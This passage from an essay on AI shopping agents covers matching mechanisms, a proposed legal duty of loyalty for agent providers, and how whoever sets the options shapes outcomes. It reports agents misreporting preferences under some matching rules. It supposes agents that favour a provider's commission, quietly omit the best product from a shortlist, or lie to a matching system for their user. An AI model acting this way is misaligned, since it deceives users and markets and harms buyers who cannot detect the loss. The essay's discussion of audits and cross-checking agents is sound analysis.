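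Agents seem to find ways to game matching rules readily. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tests several rules for matching two groups and reports that deferred acceptance produced stable matches more often than free negotiation. But agents misreported their preferences extensively under the Boston mechanism, which favours people who rank an option first, so honestly listing a popular choice can hurt anyone who doesn't get it. They were also less truthful under a variant of deferred acceptance in which people often feel safe being honest. A rule that works because most people don't bother to game it may therefore fail if their agents game it for them.

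*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a simulated product drop that shows the problem. Ten shopping agents competed for ten different pairs of headphones. Each agent reported how much its user cared about six features, such as sound quality. The mechanism found the combination of features on which the headphones differed most, ranked both headphones and agents by it, and matched them in that order.

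When all ten shoppers had mainstream tastes, the mechanism made no assignment. Everyone wanted the better headphones, and only six pairs were above average, so someone was bound to do worse than they could expect from a random draw. After Aldridge replaced four of the shoppers with people of contrary tastes, the mechanism achieved 99.1% of the highest possible total benefit, but one agent's user still did worse than they could expect from a random draw. A search through 200,000 false reports found one that would have raised that user's benefit by 33.6 points, when the average shopper's benefit was about 147. To work out what a false report would bring, an agent needs to know the other nine reports. A real agent would have to guess them, but repeated sales would give it plenty of practice.

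Across 100 random markets, 15.6% of agents did worse under the mechanism than their average from a random draw, compared with 50.3% under random assignment. The mechanism helped most agents, but so did letting them pick in turn, which scored about the same on a measure combining efficiency and fairness. Aldridge, who designed the mechanism, recommends checking each sale before making assignments and searching all possible assignments if the check fails. That search took 16.5 seconds with ten products, but the number of possible assignments grows too quickly for it to work with hundreds.

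No rule can provide everything. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either could turn out to value the item more, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions without an outside subsidy:

- every worthwhile trade goes ahead
- honesty pays
- both sides take part willingly
- the buyer's payment covers what the seller receives

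Better agents don't remove this limit. With many buyers and sellers, a market can meet the last three conditions by sometimes cancelling the least valuable trade and using its bids to set the price for everyone else. The deadweight loss is then at most the small gain from that trade.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue for adding a mediator to markets where AI agents act for users, because agents that each serve their own user well can still leave everyone worse off. For instance, a mediator could collect every job seeker's preferences and send each employer only the most suitable applicants. Users would then have to trust the mediator as well as their own agents.

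### A duty of loyalty

Incentive-compatible rules encourage an agent to report honestly what its user wants, but its provider may have built it to pursue something else. In many countries the law requires trustees, lawyers and some financial advisers to put their clients' interests first and not to take secret payments from the other side. Lawmakers could place a similar duty on agent providers. Shoppers have some reason to want one because a group of global banks has questioned whose interests shopping agents serve, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

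Suppose one bicycle would leave a buyer $65 better off, and another would leave them $40 better off but pay the AI agent's provider a $40 commission. An agent that counts the commission as a benefit picks the second (40 + 40 = $80), which leaves the buyer $25 worse off than the first would have. If the provider has to refuse commissions, the agent picks the first. If the provider has to pass them on to the buyer, the commission becomes a discount that makes the second bicycle the better choice. Disclosing the commission would protect the buyer less, because a buyer who doesn't know about the first bicycle can't tell what the commission cost them.

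Providers would need another source of income, so they might start charging for agents that are free today. A $5 fee would be a good deal for the bicycle buyer, who avoids a $25 loss, but not for someone who uses an agent only to reorder paper towels.

The duty would also be hard to enforce from sales records alone, since an agent can favour a product for many legitimate reasons. But an auditor could test the agent in a way that would be impossible with a human adviser, by giving it the same thousand requests with commissions switched on and off, much as Allouah and colleagues randomised badges in their mock store. If the agent's choices changed, the provider would have to explain why.

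An agent's loyalty to its user also needs limits. An agent willing to do anything to benefit its user would submit false reports to a matching system and list goods the user didn't own. Lawyers owe loyalty to their clients but may not lie to a court for them, and a duty of loyalty for agents would need a similar exception to protect the people they deal with.

### Who sets the options?

A serious objection to all these designs is that people can keep every formal right to decide while real authority passes to whoever sets the options. In one of Park's experiments, models ranked the groups affected by business decisions, and the training that instils a provider's values changed which groups they ranked first. A company that adopts such a model therefore also adopts some of its provider's priorities.

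The bicycle buyer can run into the same problem. Suppose the agent leaves the $65 bicycle off the shortlist and includes three others worth $40, $35 and $30 to the buyer. The buyer compares them carefully, chooses the best one and loses $25 without knowing it. In the approval formula, q is zero for this kind of mistake because nothing on the screen reveals it, so asking for approval isn't worthwhile however large the loss.

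Mandates have a similar weakness, because buyers can sign only for the limits that the form includes. A form with fields for price, shop and date makes those limits easy to enforce but leaves the agent to judge comfort. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) suggests that the most valuable position in business payments is shifting towards those who decide what the software may do. In Aldridge's mechanism, the range of products on sale determines the scale used for matching, so a shopper who cares mostly about a feature that barely varies among those products has little influence over the result.

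The objection is weaker for controls that limit losses. A $250 cap limits what a buyer can lose no matter how the agent chose its shortlist, and a buyer can stop the next purchase by withdrawing permission, even if they never understood the last one. But a cap doesn't help the buyer discover a better bicycle that the agent left out.

An approval screen could give buyers a chance of noticing by showing one randomly chosen listing that the agent rejected, with its reason. Checking it would take a few seconds, though a single listing out of sixty would rarely be the one that mattered. A second agent from another provider could search more thoroughly. If it had a 30% chance of finding the missing bicycle, it would be worth $7.50 to the buyer (30% of $25), enough to justify a $5 fee. It should run on a different model, since Claudius's AI manager shared many of the shop agent's blind spots. Shops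 would also have to admit both agents, which certified delegation would make easier.
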